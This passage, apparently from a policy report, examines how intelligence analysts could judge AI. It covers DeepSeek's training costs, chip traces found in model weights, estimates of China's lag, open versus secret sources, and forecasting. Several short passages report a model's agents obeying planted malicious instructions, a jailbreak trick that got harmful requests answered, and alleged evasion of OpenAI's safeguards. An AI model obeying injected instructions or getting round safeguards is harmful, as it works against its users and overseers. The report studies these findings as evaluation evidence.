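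Analysts would find it much harder to borrow scientific judgments about AI than about climate change. Climate scientists can start a model several decades in the past and compare its output with what happened, a check called hindcasting. Nobody has decades of observations of AI agents to test against. The nearest thing to the IPCC is the International AI Safety Report, but its experts disagree widely about loss of control, so analysts who borrowed from it would also take on that disagreement. In 2021, analysts set aside the people who feared that climate change threatened human existence as a small minority. They could not do the same for AI, because the chairman of the AI report, Yoshua Bengio, has often warned of that danger.

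One way around this is to make the assessment conditional, as Fingar's analysts did when they assumed that the climate would change as the IPCC forecast. An AI estimate might assume that by 2028 agents can work for weeks without supervision, and then judge what armies, criminals and governments would do with them. Busy officials may remember the consequences and forget the assumption. That did little harm in 2008, because most scientists thought the climate assumption was sound, but an assumption about AI in 2028 could be wrong within months.

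In 2021 the analysts made uncertain judgements about states, but they based them on solid science. On the control question the science would be uncertain too, so they might have to report low confidence throughout. The matching question is easier, because independent testers can score Chinese and American models on the same tasks.

Climate analysts could also take their time. The IPCC publishes a full assessment about every seven years, and the NIC issued its main climate papers in 2008, 2016 and 2021 without much risk that the physics would change in between. An AI paper on that schedule would be mostly out of date before the next one appeared. The faster pace of AI has one advantage, which is that readers can check a judgement within a year or two, while nobody could fully check Fingar's judgement on state failure until 2030.

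Climate and AI also differ in who holds the data. Public bodies measure temperature and sea level and publish the results, and MEDEA began because the government had useful satellite images that scientists lacked. AI companies hold data that the government lacks, so a MEDEA for AI would need companies to open their incident records and internal tests to cleared scientists. President Clinton could release the satellite images by signing an order because the government owned them, but a president could release OpenAI's logs only if Congress passed a law or the company agreed.

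Foreign rivalry gives the agencies a better reason to work on AI than they had to work on climate. Few governments keep weather information secret, which is why Fingar could say that outsiders might do so much of the work. Chinese developers keep secrets about their unreleased models, and foreign spies conceal what they have stolen. Open sources would leave gaps on the matching and theft questions, and filling such gaps is the agencies' job.

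Rivalry also makes AI harder to drop from the threat list. AI has its own heading in the 2026 assessment, and most of the text under it is about leadership, chips and competition with China. Only two sentences cover concerns about the technology itself, and a future DNI who disliked them could delete both without changing the rest of the section.

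## How well did governments and outsiders estimate China's AI after DeepSeek?

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best available test of how well outsiders can judge a Chinese developer. Its main models are "open-weight", meaning that it publishes their weights and anyone can download, run and study them. Since January 2025, rival companies, private analysts, members of Congress and government testers have publicly estimated DeepSeek's costs, its chips or how far it trails American developers. Later evidence supports some of those estimates better than others.

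### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek released V3, a large language model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on several tests. Within days DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

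Investors took a week to react. On 27 January they sold technology shares heavily. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips for training AI, lost about 17 percent of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Many investors had concluded that a Chinese firm had matched American models for less than $6 million, a figure DeepSeek had published a month earlier, and that AI companies might need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy.

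DeepSeek updated both models during 2025 and released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro. Before the release, it withheld V4 from American chipmakers, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say*.

### What did the $5.6 million pay for?

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU hours, where a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour.

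| Step | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Main training (14.8 × 180,000) | 2,664,000 |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 |
| Final training to improve its answers | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

At $2 per GPU hour, the total cost is $5.576 million. The main training would have taken about 54 days on 2,048 chips, which agrees with the researchers' statement that it took less than two months.

The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total covers only the final training of one model. It leaves out:

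- earlier research and trial runs, which the researchers themselves said they had excluded
- staff salaries
- the purchase of chips and data centres, except for the share that a rental price would cover during those hours
- R1's extra training, which the company put at $294,000 in an article in *Nature* in September 2025

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay soon after the market fall that V3 was cheaper to train than its American counterparts, but by much less than people were claiming. He thought its cost was roughly what he would expect from the industry's steady gains in efficiency. He also mentioned a report he could not confirm that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips worth about $1 billion. At that average price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million, or about seven times the published training cost.

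Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for strict export controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement. But readers did not have to trust him on the accounting, because DeepSeek had already disclosed the main exclusion.

Outsiders could also check DeepSeek's report that training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU hours. Anyone who downloads the model can count its 671 billion weights. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) combines that count with a common rule of thumb for how much text a model of a given size needs, and estimates about 2.5 million GPU hours. The similar result makes DeepSeek's figure plausible but doesn't prove it, because DeepSeek could have trained on more text than it disclosed.

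The efficiency gain was probably real too. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta spent 30.84 million GPU hours on Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek spent on V3, and used better chips, but the result was no better than V3. Part of the saving came from a design called mixture-of-experts, in which only a fraction of the model processes each token. Investors mistakenly treated the cost of one efficient training run as the cost of building an AI company.

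### Which chips did DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek may have owned more than the 2,048 chips that trained V3. SemiAnalysis, a private chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips. The House Select Committee on China adopted that figure in April 2025, when it concluded that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips "currently" restricted from export to China.

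The word "currently" matters because many of those chips were probably legal when Nvidia sold them. SemiAnalysis's total included 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules, and 10,000 A100s, an older type that High-Flyer had already used in a supercomputer. The remaining 10,000 were H100s. Gregory Allen, an American policy analyst, told the House science committee that H800 exports were legal for about a year but that China had never been able to buy H100s legally.

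Allen also explained why DeepSeek's own account could not settle the matter. If it had trained V3 on H100s, saying so would have meant admitting to a breach of American law, so it had a reason to name only H800s. He knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China before October 2023.

A sharper dispute began in December 2025, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation that American rules barred from China. The report cited six unnamed sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. Dealers had allegedly installed servers in data centres abroad, dismantled them, got them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly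 using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* quotes Nvidia as saying it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers".

Two months later a senior Trump administration official made a more specific claim to Reuters (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, and would remove technical signs of the American chips before releasing the model. The official would not explain how the government got this information. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

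### The traces in the weights

Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026) presented technical evidence about the chips, based only on the models' published weights.

Developers fill a model with random numbers before they train it. Software divides the work of generating them among a chip's processor cores, so the pattern depends partly on the number of cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue's group searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting settings and hardware layouts for ones that reproduced the traces. The traces in V4-Flash matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, and those in V4-Pro matched one with 152.

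Searching so many combinations will turn up some matches by accident. The group expected the strongest accidental match to be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, but the best match for each of the six models it linked to Blackwell was at least 49 above. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The only alternative explanation the group found was specially configured AMD chips, which it ruled out for V4-Flash and thought very unlikely for V4-Pro.

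The finding supports part of what the official told Reuters in February. DeepSeek used Blackwells to create V4's starting values, and very probably for training too, although a developer could do the two steps on different machines. If DeepSeek tried to remove signs of the chips, as the official expected, it left this one. The traces don't show whether the chips were in Inner Mongolia or had been smuggled. Chinese firms could rent Blackwells abroad, which did not seem to be illegal in itself at the time, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that nearby Malaysia imported about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, according to UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*.

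The same method cannot settle the older argument over whether DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800s it named or on H100s, which it could not legally buy. V3's weights match Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, but the H800, H100 and H200 are all Hopper chips and leave the same traces in the weights.

DePue's group also estimated the size of each training run from the model's size and the amount of training text. It thought V4-Pro needed about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. The Information's figure of "several thousand" fits within that range, but the range is wide enough to fit many other figures too.

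In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. This was a significant change from the earlier "far-fetched", but he was speaking about smuggling in general and did not confirm the allegations about DeepSeek.

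### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

The House committee also judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy leading American models. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract the reasoning behind its models' answers, and had used those models to grade answers and filter training data. Other American companies said they had "high confidence" that DeepSeek had done such things. The official who spoke to Reuters in February 2026 thought V4 had probably relied on distillation. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that Google has complained about Chinese start-ups too.

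DeepSeek partly replied in its *Nature* article. It wrote that V3 had learned from web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly, but that this was incidental. That could explain why DeepSeek's models sometimes phrase things like OpenAI's, which OpenAI had offered as evidence. This explanation doesn't address the allegation that employees used OpenAI accounts under false names.

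The committee's judgement sounds like an intelligence assessment, but it rests largely on accounts from DeepSeek's competitors, whose records the public has not seen. OpenAI's account logs would be much better evidence than the style of a chatbot's answers, because they might show who asked the questions, how many they asked and whether the requests looked like an attempt to build training data.

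If DeepSeek relied heavily on American models, V3's cost understates the cost of building such a model without them. In that case, DeepSeek could still follow American developers closely but might struggle to overtake them, because it would have no better models to copy once it caught up.

### How many months behind?

Public estimates of China's lag range from about two months to 18. In April 2025, the House committee quoted an unnamed American AI executive who thought that people claiming an 18-month American lead were wrong and that it was closer to three months. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition.

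| Estimate by | Date | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | Compared V3 with older American models | 7–10 months |
| Unnamed American executive | April 2025 | Personal judgement | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Index combining many tests | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| DeepSeek's own test results | April 2026 | Tests DeepSeek chose to report | About 2 months |
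| CAISI | May 2026 | 16 tests covering five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 4–7 months |

Epoch AI's figure is an average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. Amodei's estimate has held up well. He could make it within days of the market fall, without secret sources, because anyone could test V3 and he knew what his own company's older models could do.

CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025, comparing R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, but CAISI did not estimate how many months behind DeepSeek was. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A large gap in scores can close within months,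 so an official at a testing body would have had good reason to be more cautious.

The next evaluation, of V4-Pro, was more useful for the matching question. CAISI (2026) gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and used the difference to calculate the chance of success. Every 200 points of ability tripled a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 12 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

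V4-Pro seemed to match American models that were only two months old on the tests DeepSeek had reported. CAISI's suite included private tasks, and V4-Pro did much worse on some of them. It scored 44 percent on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, against 78 percent for GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, sometimes without meaning to, and they can choose which results to publish. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure more credible than DeepSeek's even though CAISI is part of the American government. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

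UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how two Chinese models, V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, did on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one that was five months older. The institute had found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months.

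The testers also tried the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model that was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at cyberattacks. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on long attacks, so the "four to seven months" in the institute's summary understates the gap there. The testers treated these results as weaker evidence because they had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

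They also warned that the result did not predict whether Chinese developers would match the large gains in cyber skill that two American models had made in April 2026. A later joint test by UK AISI and CAISI suggested that they had not yet done so. Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

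All these estimates compare released models, so they miss any stronger ones that companies in either country are holding back.

### What did anyone know before January 2025?

Outsiders could have learned a good deal about DeepSeek from public sources. In 2023, the year it was founded, Chinese media were already publishing admiring profiles that described its ambition to build AGI. SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. The Cipher Brief's contributor adds that companies in Hangzhou were worth watching because the city offered model developers the country's largest subsidy for computing power, up to $34 million a year. DeepSeek's V3 report, which included a cost table, was public for about four weeks before investors panicked.

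These signs look clearer in hindsight. Many Chinese start-ups had big offices, flattering press and ambitions to build AGI, and most of them did not alarm US investors. To show that analysts should have picked out DeepSeek, someone would have to count how many other firms showed the same signs and failed, and nobody seems to have done this.

There is much less evidence about the intelligence agencies. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, so at least a few people in the national security agencies had heard of it. But senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 and V3 had surprised them. The contributor infers that the agencies had not warned these officials, but acknowledges that much of the agencies' work is classified.

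That inference is reasonable but uncertain. Analysts may have written a warning that senior officials never read, or one too vague to be useful. Officials can also claim surprise to excuse their lack of preparation. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, is a slightly better witness because he can see classified reports. Two days after the market fall, he was still asking reporters whether DeepSeek was really as powerful as it claimed, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). If the agencies had a confident answer, it seems not to have reached or convinced him.

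Warner later said that the United States had seriously expanded its spying on AI, chips and biotechnology only in the past two or three years, according to Newsio (2025). He cited a different surprise, a six-nanometre chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made despite export controls. His account suggests that the agencies started late, but it does not show what they knew about DeepSeek.

The agencies may have done better on V4's chips. The official who described the Blackwells in February 2026 was apparently right about the type, nine months before DePue published his evidence. But reporters had reported this even earlier, and the official's information might have come from Nvidia, customs officers or the same people who spoke to The Information. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, did cite US intelligence when he accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according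 to UA.News. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also carries traces of Blackwell. This is the clearest public case of intelligence being right about a Chinese developer's hardware, but Kratsios did not publish the intelligence report, so outsiders cannot tell how certain its analysts were.

No public evidence shows whether the agencies estimated DeepSeek's abilities, costs or lag more accurately than outsiders did. They have released no estimate from before January 2025, and no later figure to compare with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag. If they made private estimates, historians may be able to judge them in a few decades.

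### What the weights showed and what stayed hidden

Testers who have a model's weights can measure more than its scores. In 2025 CAISI found that AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same model answered 94 percent of openly harmful requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also compared prices. In 2025 an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 DeepSeek's V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests.

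The table separates what outsiders could measure from what they had to take on trust or learn some other way.

| Quantity | What outsiders could learn from the weights | Who holds better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, weak safeguards, running cost | Direct measurement | Nobody |
| Number of parameters | Exact count | Nobody |
| GPU hours for the final training | Rough estimate | DeepSeek |
| Type of chip | Generation, though not always the model | DeepSeek, Nvidia, smugglers or cloud companies |
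| Total chips, their location and how DeepSeek got them | Nothing | DeepSeek, its suppliers, customs agencies |
| Research spending and salaries | Nothing | DeepSeek and High-Flyer |
| Training on American models' answers | Hints at most | DeepSeek; American companies' account logs |
| Models not yet released | Nothing | DeepSeek |

American companies hold some of the hidden evidence about China's AI. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in a letter that Nvidia documents showed the company had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Nvidia's engineers may therefore have understood DeepSeek's methods before most American officials had heard of DeepSeek. Congress learned of the help by obtaining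 company records.

Secret collection might fill in the rows about locations, suppliers and unreleased models. Outsiders' success with the other rows depends on whether DeepSeek publishes each new model's weights. If it kept V5's weights private, testers could still question the model through its app, but they could not run it on their own machines, study it without DeepSeek watching, or search its weights for traces of the chips.

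## What can secret sources reveal about AI that open sources cannot?

Secret sources are most useful for finding facts that someone is hiding, such as how many chips a Chinese developer has bought or which American laboratory a foreign spy service plans to steal from. Intelligence analysts call these facts secrets, and they call questions that nobody can answer yet mysteries. A model's capabilities are largely a mystery until its developer has trained it, so a spy inside the company could not report them before then.

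### Secrets and mysteries

The Butler Review, Britain's 2004 inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, warned officials not to expect agencies to turn mysteries into secrets. It counted an enemy's forces and intentions as secrets, because an agency can in principle discover them, and a leader's true beliefs as a mystery (quoted in Geopolitic.ro, 2024). Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the NIC, preferred the word "puzzle" for a question that has an answer, according to the blog Military Philosopher (2007). Counting Soviet missiles was a puzzle. The answer to a mystery depends on things that have not happened yet, so an analyst can only frame the question.

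Spying on a developer's models is most useful between the first internal tests and release. Before training, the developer can use the amount of data and computing power to estimate fairly well how accurately a model will predict text. It is much harder, even for the developer, to know in advance which skills the model will have or whether it will work around a refusal. Once staff have tested the model, the results are secret, and after release anyone with access can run their own tests. An American official described DeepSeek V4's chips to Reuters about two months before the company released the model.

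For some facts about AI, the evidence exists but nobody has looked at it yet, so they are neither secrets nor mysteries. The Medicare breach was one such fact until OpenAI reviewed its own records.

A secret source can remove only some of the uncertainty about whether a Chinese developer will match the best US models within a year. Suppose an analyst sees a 50 percent chance that the developer has enough chips for a much larger training run, and puts the chance of matching at 40 percent if it has them and 10 percent if it does not. The overall estimate is then 25 percent. A well-placed source could settle the question about chips and move the estimate to 40 or 10 percent. No source could move it much closer to certainty, because the rest depends on how the training goes and what American developers do. On the American scale, 25 and 40 percent are both "unlikely", so confirming the chips would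 not change the wording of the key judgement.

### What each source can show

A human source inside a developer could describe an unreleased model, the date of the next training run, or an argument among executives about safety. But an engineer may know only one part of the project, and a paid informant has a reason to exaggerate. Intercepted messages avoid some of these problems because their writers do not expect a foreign reader. In 2014, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had broken into servers at the headquarters of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and collected executives' messages. The agency could try the same against a Chinese AI company, though the company may now expect it.

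Secret collection has an even clearer advantage on the question of theft. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had hacked into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, and watched it attack the US State Department. The Dutch warned the Americans while the attack was under way. Outsiders usually learn of such attacks only after a victim finds traces of them.

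Commercial satellite images are the best open source on data centres, which are too large to hide easily. Epoch AI combines them with building permits and company announcements to estimate a site's power, partly by counting the cooling equipment outside. The images cannot show whose model is training in a building or how much computing power a Chinese firm rents abroad.

Access to these images can also change quickly. During the war with Iran in 2026, the American company Planet Labs withheld recent images of the region at Washington's request, while the Chinese company MizarVision posted images of American forces, according to Safehouse Briefing's *OSINT Keeps Expanding. Washington Is Still Catching Up* (2026). If a government asked American firms to withhold pictures of data centres, foreign firms could still sell them.

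Companies and armies also leave records when they buy and hire. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of 343 contracts for AI-related equipment by Chinese military units and state defence companies. The study could not cover purchases that the army kept secret. In 2020 Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that investigates Chinese hackers, found a cluster of companies on the island of Hainan with similar job advertisements and overlapping contact details. The US Justice Department later described one of the companies as a front for Chinese state security.

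The table matches questions about AI to the best source for each, with an example.

| Question | Best source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How much power does a data centre have? | Satellite images, permits | Epoch AI's estimates for large AI sites |
| How many AI chips is a country importing? | Trade records | About 275,000 Nvidia chips into Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 |
| What AI equipment is a foreign army buying? | Procurement records | CSET's 343 contracts |
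| Which companies work for foreign hackers? | Job advertisements, then intercepts | Intrusion Truth's Hainan companies |
| How did a developer train a model? | The developer's papers | DeepSeek's figures for V3 |
| What type of chip did it use? | Released weights | Blackwell traces in V4 |
| How good is a released model? | Independent benchmark results | CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4-Pro |
| How good is an unreleased model? | Human sources, intercepts | No confirmed public case |
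| Whom does a spy service plan to rob? | Human sources, intercepts | The Dutch operation against Cozy Bear |
| What will the next training run produce? | None; forecasts only | None |

Open sources cover most rows of the table well, but in several of them the evidence depends on the developer choosing to publish, as DeepSeek did. Buildings, imports and large purchases are harder to conceal, so open evidence on computing power should remain available for longer than open evidence on methods.

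### Do the agencies undervalue open sources?

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is intelligence drawn from material anyone may lawfully obtain or buy. The agencies' official position is that it should come first. ODNI's *The INT of First Resort* (2024), the intelligence community's OSINT strategy for 2024 to 2026, set four goals: to coordinate data purchases and share the data, to manage collection jointly, to adopt new tools, and to train staff to common standards. ODNI also wanted agencies to stop using their most sensitive methods to get information that was already public. For AI, this would mean asking CAISI how capable a released Chinese model is and reserving secret collection for unreleased models.

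Federal News Network read the title as a tacit admission that spy agencies had traditionally preferred secret sources. *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* (Pulju, 2024), published in the CIA's journal, records a June 2024 discussion among practitioners, all of whom thought the agencies made too little use of open sources. Jason Barrett, who led open-source work at ODNI, estimated that open sources could meet 60 to 70 percent of American intelligence requirements, and a DIA official suggested 80. Barrett called 2010 to 2020 a "lost decade" for open-source budgets.

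These officials ran open-source offices and had reason to want more money for them. Their percentages cover every subject, and Pulju does not explain how they calculated them. Counting requirements may also mislead, because the few that need a spy can matter most. Still, the table suggests a similar share for AI. People who had left the agencies also told the same meeting that former colleagues were often stunned by how much was available.

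There is some evidence that analysts do not ignore open-source material. Safehouse Briefing reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe told the House in 2025 that such material was the most cited in the President's Daily Brief, the secret summary that intelligence agencies prepare for the president. But an agency can rely heavily on public material while spending little on it.

US intelligence agencies have reorganised their open-source work in different ways since 2024. *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the DIA, while cutting staff, merged its open-source centre with one that studies captured documents and devices. An official there said the merger was already bringing benefits. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) announced that the CIA had turned its digital directorate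 into one for cybersecurity, data and infrastructure, without the old directorate's open-source duties. He did not say who had taken them over. The question matters beyond the CIA because its director manages open-source work for the whole intelligence community.

The House Intelligence Committee's bill for 2027 would require the Director of National Intelligence to report how much money and how many staff each programme devotes to open sources, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Negotiators dropped larger reforms from the House's previous bill.

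One proposal at the 2024 meeting was a new open-source agency with 2,000 to 3,000 people and a budget above $1 billion. Another was a non-profit consortium, costing perhaps $20 million to run, that would find and buy data for the intelligence agencies. The consortium looks like the better fit for frontier AI, because Epoch AI, CAISI and others already do much of the specialist work, and the agencies mainly need to find it, check it and combine it with secret intelligence.

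Relying on public data has its own security problem. In November 2026 hackers breached an unclassified open-source system that the CIA and ODNI used. The breach did not involve classified information, according to a person familiar with it cited in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026). But a cybersecurity adviser pointed out that an adversary could still learn American priorities and blind spots from analysts' searches. If analysts had repeatedly searched for one data centre in Inner Mongolia, for example, a Chinese company might move its chips.

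### Experts as a source

Interpreting public evidence often takes specialist knowledge. Pulju describes how, after the Chinese army abolished insignia during the Cultural Revolution, analysts identified officers by counting the pockets on their uniforms. Anyone with a photograph could count pockets, but only a specialist knew that the number identified officers. Similarly, anyone could download V4, but it took specialists to find the traces of Blackwell chips.

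Agencies have trouble hiring and keeping AI experts. AI companies pay far more, and agencies normally give security clearances only to citizens, which rules out many leading researchers. Staff do much of their work in secure rooms, where they usually cannot bring a phone or use the ordinary internet. This makes it harder to try the latest models, and an analyst who has not used them may misjudge a report about one.

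Slow purchasing made this worse. Ratcliffe said that the CIA used to take as long as 24 months to buy a new technology for the whole agency and at least nine more to check its security. Together, that is 33 months, about twice the time between DeepSeek's V3 and V4. He said the CIA was moving towards completing most purchases within six months. In NSPM-11, the White House acknowledged a gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff, and gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules to close it. The NSA planned a new centre for AI as part of a reorganization starting in October 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

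The White House plans to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people who work outside government and can support it as needed. Trump gave the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, until 3 October 2026 to "initiate efforts" to establish it, so the agency could meet the deadline without recruiting anyone. The memorandum does not specify whether members need clearances, who will pay them, or whether they may advise on their own employers.

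A reserve could still help with all three sample questions. If the NSA obtained part of a Chinese developer's training records, a reservist who had trained large models could judge within hours whether the records described a serious attempt or a failed experiment. On the control question, reservists might distinguish alarming entries in an incident report from routine ones.

Conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid. The people who best understand OpenAI's models work for OpenAI or its competitors, and these firms could gain from a particular judgement. The NIC could ask people from several firms, publish their affiliations in the estimate, and give more weight to academics and former employees on questions about a single company, though former employees may still own shares. Analysts could also consult experts without security clearances by asking them the technical question without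 revealing the source of the evidence. They would have to consult most foreign researchers this way.

Experts can tell an analyst which facts matter to a mystery, but they cannot remove the uncertainty. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested capability thresholds that would at least let people forecast parts of the mystery.

### Can forecasters without clearances beat analysts?

The best evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-led teams recruited volunteers to forecast the answers to nearly 500 questions about world affairs, such as elections and conflicts, most of which would be settled within a year. Organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does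 not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

The Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won IARPA's forecasting tournament so clearly that the agency dropped the other teams after two years. The project trained volunteers in probability, had some of them work in groups, and combined their forecasts with a formula that gave more weight to people with good records. It called its most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters". In 2013, Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read secret material.

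That figure is widely repeated but probably misleading. Its closest published support is a 2015 study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the project's forecasts with a prediction market on a classified network, where cleared staff bet on the same questions. The project's best way of combining forecasts beat that market. In a 2022 review of the evidence, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin pointed out that the two sides had combined individual views differently. When they looked at the project's own prediction market instead, the volunteers did about as well as the analysts. Few people traded in the classified market, which probably made its prices less accurate.

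The fairer conclusion is that volunteers using public information rivalled cleared staff, and that a good formula helped them go further. This is still awkward for the agencies, because access to secrets should have given their staff an advantage. But most of the staff traded in the market only as a side activity, and nobody compared the volunteers' forecasts with finished intelligence estimates. Such estimates can be accurate. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their main fault was expressing too much doubt.

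The tournament also left out the questions where secrets help most. IARPA could ask only about events whose outcomes would become public, so it could not ask whether a foreign service had already copied a model's weights. A 2026 criminal case shows how valuable a secret can be when it nearly settles a question. Prosecutors accused an American soldier of making more than $400,000 on Polymarket, a betting site, by using classified information about the timing of the raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The House bill would explicitly ban intelligence staff from such trading.

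The invented Chinese developer is closer to the opposite case. For an analyst whose probabilities are right, the expected Brier score is the probability multiplied by one minus the probability, which is 0.1875 at 25 percent. A source who settles the question about chips would move the analyst's estimate to either 40 percent (a score of 0.24) or 10 percent (0.09), for an average score of 0.165. A perfectly reliable spy would therefore reduce the expected error by only 12 percent. A good public forecaster might make up that difference by judging the training itself better.

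Government-linked platforms already ask the public to make forecasts about AI. CSET started one, Foretell, in 2020, with AI among its main subjects. It became INFER, which the University of Maryland's intelligence research laboratory helped to run for government users, and RAND later took it over. British civil servants can make forecasts on Cosmic Bazaar, an internal platform the government launched in 2020. Analysts could put the matching question on a public platform and compare the public's answer with their own.

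Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, however. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 percent. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level results in July 2025. One miss does not prove that forecasters are poor at AI questions. An intelligence agency with a source in every laboratory would have had the same problem in 2022, because the models that succeeded did not yet exist.

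## How should model testing and risk judgement be divided among agencies?

Once a company has trained a model, testers can measure skills that forecasters could only guess at. Since 2024 the US government has divided that testing in two ways. Biden put a civilian institute in charge and asked the NSA and the Department of Energy to run classified tests in their fields. In June 2026 Trump gave the director of the NSA the main decision, on which models are good enough at cyberattacks to need a government review. Both presidents gave detailed instructions about measuring what a model can do but very few about judging who would use it to do harm, which is what intelligence analysts know most about.

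### Biden's division of the work

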